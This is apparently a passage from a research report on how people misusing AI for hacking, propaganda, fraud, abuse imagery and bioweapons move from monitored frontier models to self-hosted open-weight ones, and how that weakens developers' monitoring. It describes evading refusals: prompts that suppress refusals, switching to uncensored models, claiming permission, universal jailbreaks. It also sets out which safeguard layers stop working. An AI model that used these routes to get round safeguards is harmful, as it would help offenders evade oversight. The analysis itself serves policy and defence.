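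The results disappointed many of them. Forum users estimated that a good set-up would cost between $5,000 and $50,000, and warned that the models made things up. A seller of hacking tools called self-hosting "more of a burden than something productive" and still found commercial models useful. Most users who ran into restrictions looked for a more lenient commercial provider or tried to persuade their current provider's model to comply. This was before GLM-5.2 came out, so the complaint about quality may no longer hold.

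Other attackers use the exposed servers described earlier. Sysdig found an attack tool that relied on one running Ollama, which doesn't require a password by default. Zenity Labs set up decoy versions of these servers and caught three operators between March and May 2026. Two had connected automated hacking programs to the decoys, and the third was running a Codex agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals.

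In these cases the server's owner could record everything, and Zenity did. But most people who leave a server open by accident probably don't check what strangers ask it. Decoys also attract only attackers who need someone else's server, so they provide no evidence about attackers who run a model on their own servers.

### Influence operations and fraud

Nearly all the evidence on propaganda and fraud comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives one of the few detailed accounts of a large organisation running its own models. According to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign against critics of the Chinese government that used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

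In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, most with few or no views, that didn't appear to come from its models.

OpenAI knows about the local models only because someone used ChatGPT for office work. If the user had edited the reports with Qwen as well, OpenAI might not have seen the operation at all. As with the surveillance platform in Mali, counting the whole operation as observable would overstate what OpenAI could see.

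Other Chinese propagandists still preferred ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Both had to hide their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. They could have used a Chinese model without hiding it, and OpenAI says it doesn't know why they didn't.

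Some propagandists may have gained little from using a better model. In a Russian operation that OpenAI disrupted, one prompt produced seven posts, six of which appeared on X, each from a different account. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. If reach depends mostly on the account, a propagandist loses little by switching to a weaker model and may choose based on price and convenience.

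Some groups use models from more than one company. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. Chinese-speaking users planned phishing with ChatGPT and researched how to automate it with DeepSeek.

The published fraud cases show even less sign of a move to open models. OpenAI banned a network, very probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and its API to run fake dating services aimed at Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the victims, then people using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for a series of invented tasks. The scammers' messages suggest they were talking to hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

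Many of the scammers' requests were for ordinary business help. They used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse accounts and help maintain the website. One user asked for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". In a second Cambodian operation, which posed as law firms that could recover money lost to fraud, translation was the most common request. Since closed models rarely refuse such work, fraudsters have little reason to switch away from them.

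Scammers may also be absent from the open-weight record because nobody is looking for them there. Victims can't tell which model wrote a message, and scammers don't leave the kind of technical evidence that hackers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that AI made offenders more productive at social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up money or access. Like OpenAI, Google can observe its own models far better than anyone else's.

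### Where blocked offenders went

The cases below are the best documented, not the most typical. "Not named" means that the investigators' report doesn't identify the model.

| Case | Finder | Model | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 companies | OALABS Research | Claude Opus 4.5, some GPT-5.2-Codex | Developers' services, with a stolen Claude installation |
| Nine Mexican agencies | Gambit Security | GPT-4.1 and, through Claude Code, presumably Claude | Developers' services |
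| Bissa scanner | The DFIR Report | Not named; used Claude Code and OpenClaw | Unclear |
| VoidLink | Check Point Research | Not named | ByteDance's coding tool |
| Automated attacks from Zhuhai, China | Unit 42 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's API |
| Thai and Afghan governments | Hunt.io | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code; route to the model unclear |
| Attack tools on decoy servers | Zenity Labs | Not named | Someone else's exposed server |
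| Chinese "cyber special operations" | OpenAI | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen | ChatGPT for reports, local models for operations |
| Propaganda about US data centres | OpenAI | ChatGPT | OpenAI's app, with location hidden |
| Cambodian dating scam | OpenAI | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | OpenAI's services |

Few cases show what an offender did after a refusal or a ban. In the clearest one, Cisco Talos had a hacker's prompts from before and after he switched models. The hacker, a Spanish speaker, spent a long time trying to get a model to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When it kept refusing, he switched to an uncensored model, which complied immediately. In at least one attack, his agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. Talos doesn't name either model or say where the second one ran, so the case shows that he switched models but not necessarily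 that he hosted the second one himself.

Unit 42 doesn't establish that the hacker turned to DeepSeek only after OpenAI had refused his requests. He was also testing Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, so he may just have been comparing products. However, he reached the American tools through a middleman and connected directly to DeepSeek. Unit 42 thinks he used the middleman to make himself harder to trace. If so, he worried more about being seen by American companies than by a Chinese one.

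Some offenders move to another company that can also see their activity. In 2025, Anthropic exposed a propaganda operation that OpenAI linked to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. They may have switched to Claude after OpenAI banned them or already been using both companies' models. Either way, a developer could still see their activity, although Anthropic had to detect them separately.

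Other offenders stay with one model. One person in Talos' logs was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model began to object only after it had written the basic tool, and he kept arguing with it instead of looking for another. Most of the offenders Talos studied got what they wanted by claiming to have permission. That would work less often with stricter models, so the offenders' loyalty so far is little evidence of what they would do if refusals became common.

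These cases show that blocked offenders can find alternatives, but not how many do. A developer that bans an account usually can't see what its owner does next, and an outsider who finds an attacker using DeepSeek may not know that another company had already banned him. People who gave up after a ban are the hardest to find, since they leave no later attack to investigate. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent blocked offenders who carried on elsewhere.

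### Why sexual-abuse imagery moved early

People who make sexual-abuse imagery had good open models years before hackers did. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, let people produce high-quality pictures with modest computing power. After that, closed models could get much better without giving these offenders a strong reason to return to them.

They also had more to fear from a monitored service. A hacker can claim to be testing his own company's security, but someone requesting sexual images of a child has no comparable excuse. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that American platforms must report such material to a national child-protection centre once they become aware of it. A closed model adds little to the offender's chance of success, and detection could lead to prison.

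In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured the supply of open image models that people had adapted for harmful uses. They searched eight model-sharing sites with 99 keywords taken from the sites' own rules, then used GPT-5 to classify each result based on its title, description and sample images. They identified 23,947 models published between October 2022 and May 2026. The most popular had more than 19 million downloads.

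That total greatly overstates the number of models made for abuse. Wang and colleagues call a use harmful if any of the major sites prohibits or restricts it, so the total includes ordinary pornography and copyright infringement. They also count each version and copy separately. The classifier put 1,105 models (4.6%) in the category for sexual content involving minors and 935 (3.9%) in the category for images of real people, and some models may be in both. But the total leaves out models whose descriptions didn't reveal a harmful use, and any that people share privately.

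The study also gives the best evidence of displacement for any type of misuse, although it tracks models rather than the people using them. On 23 April 2025 Civitai, the largest of the sites, tightened its rules. The next day, many models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. 12% of the models were still accessible there after their original sites had banned them. When a model-sharing site bans a model, offenders may just download it elsewhere, unlike offenders banned by an AI company, who lose access to its model.

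Some of this use goes through hosted services. Two companies offered 3,930 of the models through APIs and could log what customers did with them. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that websites for making fake nude images of real people get more than 40 million visitors a month. The operators of these websites can also see the requests, but they are unlikely to report their customers because they are providing the harmful service themselves.

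Mai and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, which reported 26,385% more AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 than in 2024. That is about 265 times as many, so the 2024 number was probably small. The charity can count only the videos that are found, and people who share them rarely reveal how they made them, so the figure doesn't show what share came from open models. But the charity had earlier found that offenders prefer open models, and together the two findings suggest that frontier developers couldn't see most of the growth.

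### The thin record on biology

This report has no cases of biological misuse from sources other than the developers. Anthropic's cases, described earlier, include the bird flu researcher and the life-science platform that sent refused requests to a competitor's model rather than a self-hosted one. That platform is the only sign of displacement in this field.

The absence of outside cases is weak evidence that nobody uses open models for this purpose. Hackers' victims may investigate a break-in, and abuse images circulate online, but someone who asks a self-hosted model about a dangerous virus leaves no victim or public trace unless he goes much further. It is also hard to tell dangerous intent from legitimate research in the record, since a scientist and a would-be attacker may ask the same questions.

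## What monitoring-based safety strategies lose as the share shrinks

Frontier developers use evidence of misuse on their models to stop offenders, improve their safeguards, warn victims and authorities, and judge whether a model is safe enough to release. When an offender moves to a model that nobody monitors, developers immediately lose the ability to stop him. They lose the other benefits more slowly, because tests, paid hackers and outside investigators can supply some of the same information.

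### The layers that protect Claude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company tries to keep people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. The company applies its strictest safeguards to models that might seriously help people who have only basic technical training. Several of these safeguards deal with jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's refusals.

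| Layer | What it does | After an offender leaves Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Block dangerous questions and answers | No longer affect him |
| Offline monitoring | Searches past conversations for jailbreaks | Has none of his new conversations to search |
| Access controls | Limit who can use Claude without the classifiers | Still keep other offenders out |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders to find jailbreaks | Continues as before |
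| Threat intelligence | Looks for jailbreaks and stolen keys on criminal sites | Continues, but concerns a model he no longer uses |
| Rapid response | Repairs the safeguards after a jailbreak | Protects only against people still using Claude |
| Security of the weights | Keeps thieves from copying the model | Still keeps Claude from becoming an unmonitored model |

The safety layers that could stop a particular offender no longer work once that person switches away from Claude. Most of the other layers make Claude harder to misuse, which has no effect on someone running GLM-5.3.

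### Stopping offenders

Classifiers work best against long projects, because each question gives them another chance to block a dangerous request. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If each dangerous question independently had only a 10% chance of being blocked, someone with 30 questions would have a 4% chance of getting every answer (0.9³⁰). Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a field and so could let someone get answers for the whole project. It is less sure what would happen if a novice could get a complete plan in a single session. Someone who runs their own model can ask any number of questions without the risk that a developer's classifiers will block them.

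A closed model's developer can also cut off access quickly. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, although the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the models.

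A simple formula gives the share of harm that blocking and banning prevent:

harm prevented = observable share × fraction stopped × fraction not displaced

The observable share here is weighted by harm. The fraction stopped is how much of the observable misuse the developer notices and blocks. The last factor is how much of the blocked misuse ends instead of continuing on another model.

| | Before | After |
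|---|---|---|
| Observable share | 80% | 30% |
| Fraction stopped | 50% | 50% |
| Fraction displaced | 20% | 60% |
| Fraction not displaced | 80% | 40% |
| Harm prevented | 32% | 6% |

In this example, the developer is as good at catching offenders as before but prevents less than a fifth as much harm. Prevention would have dropped to 12% if only the observable share had fallen, and to 16% if only displacement had risen. The observable share and displacement are likely to change together, since better open-weight models give offenders a reason to leave before they are blocked and an alternative if they are. The displacement figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many blocked offenders carry on elsewhere.

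Blocking more requests may not help. If the developer in the second column stopped 80% of the misuse it could see, but displacement rose from 60% to 75%, it would still prevent only 6% of the harm (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25).

The formula underestimates prevention when the other model is worse. If displaced offenders do half as much harm with their new model, the last factor becomes 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, and prevention is 10.5% instead of 6%. This benefit disappears as open-weight models become as useful to offenders as the closed models that refuse them.

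### Learning from live attempts

Developers can study real attempts at misuse to find holes in their safeguards. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, incidents, bug bounties and red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers). Under that plan, a small model would scan conversations using little compute and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

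By February 2026, Anthropic had lowered the priority of offline monitoring because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. For biology, it was relying more on its bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month. These hackers would keep looking for jailbreaks even if every malicious user stopped using Anthropic's models.

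Software can now do much of their work too. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight dangerous questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. A developer with such a system can rely much less on real offenders to find out whether its classifiers can withstand an attack.

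But the test used questions that Anthropic had already chosen. Real offenders also show developers which questions to worry about and how people disguise them. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five cases of biological research with possible weapons uses led the company to ban accounts and strengthen its safeguards. If such people used only their own models, Anthropic could still test its defences, but it would have to guess more about what to defend against.

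A developer could also misinterpret an absence of jailbreaks on criminal sites. By February, Anthropic's contractors had searched such sites and found no universal jailbreak for its stronger classifiers. Anthropic admits that it can't tell whether there were none or its contractors hadn't reached the places where people trade them. As open-weight models improve, another possible explanation is that few people will pay for a way around Claude's safeguards when they can download a model that rarely refuses.

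### Warning victims and authorities

A developer can sometimes warn a victim before an attack, because offenders discuss their plans with the model. When Anthropic investigated GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, it identified targets from the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as from its live operations. Outside investigators usually start with a break-in, so they have no comparable way to find the organisations an attacker plans to target next.

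Outsiders can still work out how an attack operates. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it had malware ready for their phones and computers. Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. Unless Anthropic had tipped Microsoft off, this suggests investigators can uncover such a method without access to the attacker's AI account.

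General advice to defenders survives better than specific warnings. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of tests showing that AI is especially good at automating phishing, which would be reason enough for companies to train their staff and improve their email filters. Anthropic has also matched the activity of the 832 banned accounts to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and published some of the results in Verizon's breach report. If the most skilled hackers leave Claude, this kind of study will increasingly describe the techniques of the less skilled ones who stay.

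Authorities lose individual tips and also a broader view of the threat. Lawfare warns that if the US government can't identify and investigate attacks that use AI, it will lack the evidence to adapt its defences and update its threat assessment.

### How counts can mislead

As the observable share falls, a developer's own figures can suggest that misuse is declining when it is growing.

| | First year | Second year |
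|---|---|---|
| All misuse | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases |
| Observable share | 60% | 25% |
| Cases on the developers' systems | 600 | 500 |
| Cases elsewhere | 400 | 1,500 |

If misuse doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 cases while the share on frontier developers' systems fell from 60% to 25%, the cases on those systems would fall from 600 to 500. An analyst who knew the new share could divide 500 by 25% and calculate the correct total, but one who assumed the share was still 60% would estimate 833 cases and conclude that misuse had fallen.

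Published enforcement figures could rise or fall. If misuse on developers' systems fell from 600 cases in the first year to 500 in the second, but the fraction they detected rose from a fifth to three-tenths, the cases they caught would rise from 120 to 150. That increase of a quarter would come from better detection, and would still hide most of the growth in misuse overall. Victim surveys and other outside counts could show that the figures understate this growth, but only if they are sensitive enough to detect it.

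A developer can overlook a large gap in monitoring even on its own systems. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also kept suspicious conversations from reaching reviewers.

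Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards because it still had the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody could carry out such a search for self-hosted models.

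### Evidence for release decisions

Much of the evidence in Anthropic's risk reports comes from tests, so the reports depend less on observed misuse than these examples might suggest. In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, and every participant made errors serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic could repeat the trial even if offenders stopped using Claude.

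Better open-weight models would reduce Claude's contribution to the danger, however, without making the plans any less dangerous. If the comparison group had used an open-weight model and scored 50%, Claude would have improved the score by only about a quarter.

The trial also can't show who would try to make a weapon or how skilled they would be. Anthropic lists this as one reason it can't confidently translate test results into real-world risk. Watching actual offenders reduces that uncertainty, so assessments become more theoretical as offenders leave monitored services.

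Anthropic reports risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what its own models add to the risk from other developers' models. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In February, Anthropic rated both risks "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons. In August, after discovering the gap in its contractor monitoring, it revised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February to "low", according to The Next Web.

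Neither Anthropic's marginal risk rating nor its absolute risk rating includes the danger from unmonitored models. As open-weight models improve, Anthropic's marginal contribution to risk shrinks, because offenders can get the same help elsewhere. Its absolute risk rating doesn't change, because Anthropic calculates it as if everyone had Anthropic's safeguards. Both ratings could therefore stay low while the real risk of an attack grew.

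### When other developers release comparable models

An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

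Anthropic's policy commits it to keeping its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, so a dangerous open-weight release would not by itself justify switching them off.

When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with its models, the policy does let it argue that they add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", even if the industry's total risk is high. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, must join the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy in approving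 the risk report.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports give Anthropic a way to signal when it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable. That makes the argument easier to scrutinize but doesn't reduce the risk. If every developer reasoned that its own model added little to what was already available, all of them could go ahead while the total risk kept rising.

Two of Anthropic's other commitments depend on its rivals' progress and safeguards. They apply to models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic alone is close to such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match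 or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it has done so.

One open-weight model at that level could mean that neither commitment applies. Anthropic would no longer have the lead, and the model's developer would struggle to argue that it had contained the risk from weights that anyone can modify. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where these commitments don't apply, but the policy would not require it.

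### Harms that add up and harms that happen once

The value of partial monitoring depends on the kind of harm. Fraud losses add up, so a developer that prevents a tenth of them saves a tenth of the money, even if everyone else does nothing. Banks can also refund some victims and learn from each new scam. But a single successful biological attack could cause a catastrophe, so what matters there is whether anyone succeeds at all.

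Suppose ten groups are trying to make such a weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with help from a capable model. If all ten get that help, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the only capable models are closed and their safeguards deny help to nine of the groups, the chance is about 3%. Then someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. The closed models' safeguards work as well as before, but the chance rises to about 12% if five of the blocked groups switch to the open-weight model, and back to 18% if all nine do.

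With probabilities this small, the total risk is also close to the sum of the risks from each group, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain why one open-weight model matters so much more for biological weapons than for scams. The main reason is that closed models rarely refuse scammers, so scammers have little need of a new model, while every group that persists with a biological weapon has a strong reason to look for a new model. Attackers also need only one permissive model, so safeguards on all the others may achieve little.

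Monitoring also gives defenders fewer chances to learn from what they miss when the threat is a biological attack. A developer that misses a new kind of scam can study the first thousand cases and block the next. Anthropic points out that a biological attack might come without early warning signs, and that robust defences are hard to build. It considers a chemical catastrophe less likely, partly because attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks first, which others could detect before the harm became catastrophic. The authorities would notice those attacks without AI logs, whichever model had helped.

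One way to make open-weight models safer without monitoring is to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) describes an experiment called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models scored close to chance on tests of that knowledge but kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. After further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, the models still scored well below unfiltered ones.

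The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them, for example through a search tool. No defence in the experiment withstood an attack that combined this with retraining. Attackers can also avoid filtering the same way they can avoid monitoring, by choosing a model whose developer didn't do it. That includes any older unfiltered model that people have already downloaded.

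### Abilities that only the newest models have

Even if most offenders leave monitored services, monitoring still protects against misuse of capabilities that only the newest closed models have, at least until an open-weight model has them too.

This may matter most for new kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists (perhaps hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models might significantly help such teams but didn't meet this threshold. If a closed model is the first to cross it, safeguards on that model could for a time keep the ability from everyone except the developer and the customers it trusts.

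The developer would have to watch for the right kinds of use. In February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to every use that might contribute to a new weapon, partly because blocking all such uses could hold back useful medical research. By July, its policy included a plan to cover the most likely routes to such a weapon.

The weights also have to stay secret, because anyone who steals them can run the newest model unmonitored. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. These excluded groups may be among the few who could develop a new biological weapon.

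Protection against misuse of any one ability is temporary. If attackers' access to it creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the risk over ten years is about 9.6%. Denying them access for the first five months reduces this only to about 9.2%, unless defenders use those months to build lasting protection.

Closed models keep gaining new abilities, though, so monitoring can protect against each one in turn. Even if developers saw only a tenth of all misuse, monitoring could limit harm from the most dangerous abilities for a while, but it would do very little about scams.

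## A forecast of the observable share by type of misuse

How much harm monitoring can still prevent in 2028 or 2030 depends on what share of misuse still happens on the major developers' systems. Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of that share. Wehner comes closest in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* He writes that defenders may lose "substantial visibility" in the next few years. He expects them to collect more data on AI attacks overall but to find the most advanced attacks harder to detect. He gives no percentage or specific date.

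### Published forecasts of what drives the share

Forecasters have estimated the chances of some events that would change the observable share, such as open-weight models catching up completely. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will rank first on a major general leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, with a tie counting as half a day. FutureSearch puts the chance of an open-weight model briefly taking first place at 35% to 45%. The median lead lasts about seven weeks, so an open-weight model would probably have to take first place more than once to reach 91 days.

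In about June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a trend line on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on that date. He didn't believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was three months behind, according to Raschka's calculation from Artificial Analysis scores.

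Prediction markets are less useful here, because their terms rarely match the question. In June 2026, *Stephen Casper*, a play-money Manifold market named after an AI safety researcher, gave a 90% chance that a system with Mythos-level hacking ability would become widely available by the end of the year. A closed model with a public API would count, so the market could resolve to yes without developers losing any visibility of misuse. Manifold traders also gave a 74% chance that open-source AI will remain at least a year behind proprietary AI. However, most recent measurements put the general lag at six months or less, and a CAISI test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, cited by FutureSearch, put it at eight months. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covers 1 January of several years. The answer was no for 2024 and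 yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026.

Government restrictions could also change the observable share. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.

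These odds also cover restrictions on closed models, which could push users towards open-weight ones. The odds are therefore not the chance that governments will keep dangerous open-weight models out of circulation.

### What encryption did to child-abuse reports

None of these forecasts covers how fast offenders will leave monitored models once they can. The best outside comparison comes from messaging. American platforms must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Between December 2023 and the summer of 2024, Meta made end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, the default on Facebook Messenger. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024.

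More than half of that drop came from a change in counting. In March 2024, Meta began bundling reports about the same viral image or video, so one report could cover many incidents. *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (Souras, 2025), given to Congress by NCMEC's chief legal officer, includes the figures that separate the effect of this change from the rest of the drop.

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Reports in 2023 | 36.2 |
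| Reports in 2024 | 20.5 |
| Incidents in 2024, after undoing the bundling | 29.2 |
| Drop due to bundling | 8.7 |
| Remaining drop | 7.0 |
| Facebook's own drop, after adjustment | 6.9 |

Souras considers encryption the most probable cause of the remaining drop, which is 19% of the 2023 total. Meta had also stopped reporting some images that broke its rules but not the law, but she estimates that this removed at most 200,000 reports. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) writes that bundling "contributed significantly" to the drop in 2024. Bundling did lower the raw count, but it can't explain the remaining drop of 6.9 million, because NCMEC had already adjusted for it.

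Encryption may not explain all of the 6.9 million either. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less in 2024, for reasons NCMEC couldn't identify, and something similar could have happened at Facebook. But Meta's employees warned in 2023 of a loss of about this size, 7.5 million reports a year from Messenger, according to IBTimes UK's *Unsealed Court Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse* (2026).

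The total barely recovered in 2025, when NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million about suspected abuse images in AI training data. Reports of adults approaching children online for sex rose from 546,000 to 1.4 million, partly because a new law made companies report them. Without these two groups, the total would have fallen by about a million, though bundling reports for the whole year instead of ten months could explain the drop. Meta could still see a lot, and filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026).

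Messenger also provides a rough measure of how slowly people leave a monitored service by choice. In February 2019, Meta estimated that encrypting Messenger would have cut its reports for the previous year from 18.4 million to 6.4 million, a loss of 12 million. By 2023, the expected loss was 7.5 million. Meta's WhatsApp was already encrypted in 2019, so offenders on Messenger had a free alternative throughout. If the whole decline came from offenders moving to encrypted apps, about 9% left each year. Meta then made encryption the default on Messenger, and the offenders who had stayed disappeared from view within about eight months without having to do anything.

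The 9% is only a rough guide, since the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of reports, and new offenders would have replaced some of those who left. Some people who share such material are trying to raise the alarm and have no reason to hide. Offenders also had a reason to stay that AI users don't have, since a hacker can change models without bringing anyone with him. A Meta safety executive wrote in 2019 that Facebook let abusers find children and each other and then move easily to Messenger, while WhatsApp made it hard to meet strangers.

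A change in law can also abruptly reduce how much abuse companies detect. In December 2020, EU law stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse material, and reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again, but it expired on 3 April 2026. A privacy law that stopped AI developers from searching their logs could similarly reduce the detected share of misuse, though not the observable share.

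The best evidence for a faster rate of switching comes from American companies on OpenRouter. Chinese models' share of their tokens rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to about 58% in mid-July 2026. At that pace, about half of the remaining use of other models moves to Chinese ones each year. Many hackers can switch as easily as these companies.

### Serious intrusions, worked through

The forecast for each type of misuse starts from the present share and asks what part of the work open-weight models can do, when they become able to do it, and what fraction of the offenders who could switch do so each year:

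future share = present share × (k + m × (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here m is the fraction of the misuse that open-weight models can handle, and k = 1 − m is the rest. The yearly switching rate is s, and n is the number of years offenders have had to switch, counted from the end of 2026 or from when open-weight models become good enough, whichever is later. All the present shares, inputs and forecasts below are this reference's own estimates. Each range should have roughly an 80% chance of containing the true share.

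The observable share of serious intrusions is the percentage of hacking campaigns in which a major developer's model carried out most of the hacking. Three of the five campaigns described earlier, or 60%, relied mainly on such models. If outside investigators are twice as likely to notice hackers who use American tools, the true share would be 43%. The present range is therefore 40% to 75%, with a central estimate of 60%. The upper end is high because five campaigns are a very small sample.

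Open-weight models can probably already handle about half of these campaigns. The share may be higher, since the intrusions in Anthropic's September report relied on stolen passwords and unpatched devices instead of new techniques. But GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, which suggests a lower figure. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, AISI's figure for the lag, they should match today's closed models by about mid-2027. The estimate assumes they could then handle another 30% of campaigns. The remaining 20% are against targets that improve their defences so quickly that attackers need the newest models every year.

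The central forecast below assumes that 30% of the hackers who could switch do so each year, which is halfway between the Messenger and OpenRouter rates.

| Campaigns | Part of the total | Remaining at end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models good enough now | 50% | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| Good enough from mid-2027 | 30% | 84% | 59% | 29% |
| Always need the newest models | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
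| All campaigns | 100% | 80% | 62% | 41% |
| Observable share, from 60% now | | 48% | 37% | 24% |

The low end of the range starts at 40% and assumes that half switch each year, which leaves 26% at the end of 2027, 17% at the end of 2028 and 10% at the end of 2030. The high end starts at 75% and assumes that a tenth switch each year, which leaves 70%, 65% and 55% on the same dates.

The switching rate matters most. Changing it alone raises the central forecast for 2030 from 24% to 44% if a tenth switch each year, or lowers it to 15% if half do. Delaying the mid-2027 models by a year raises the forecast only to 27%. A good study of what hackers do after a ban would therefore improve this forecast much more than a more precise estimate of the lag.

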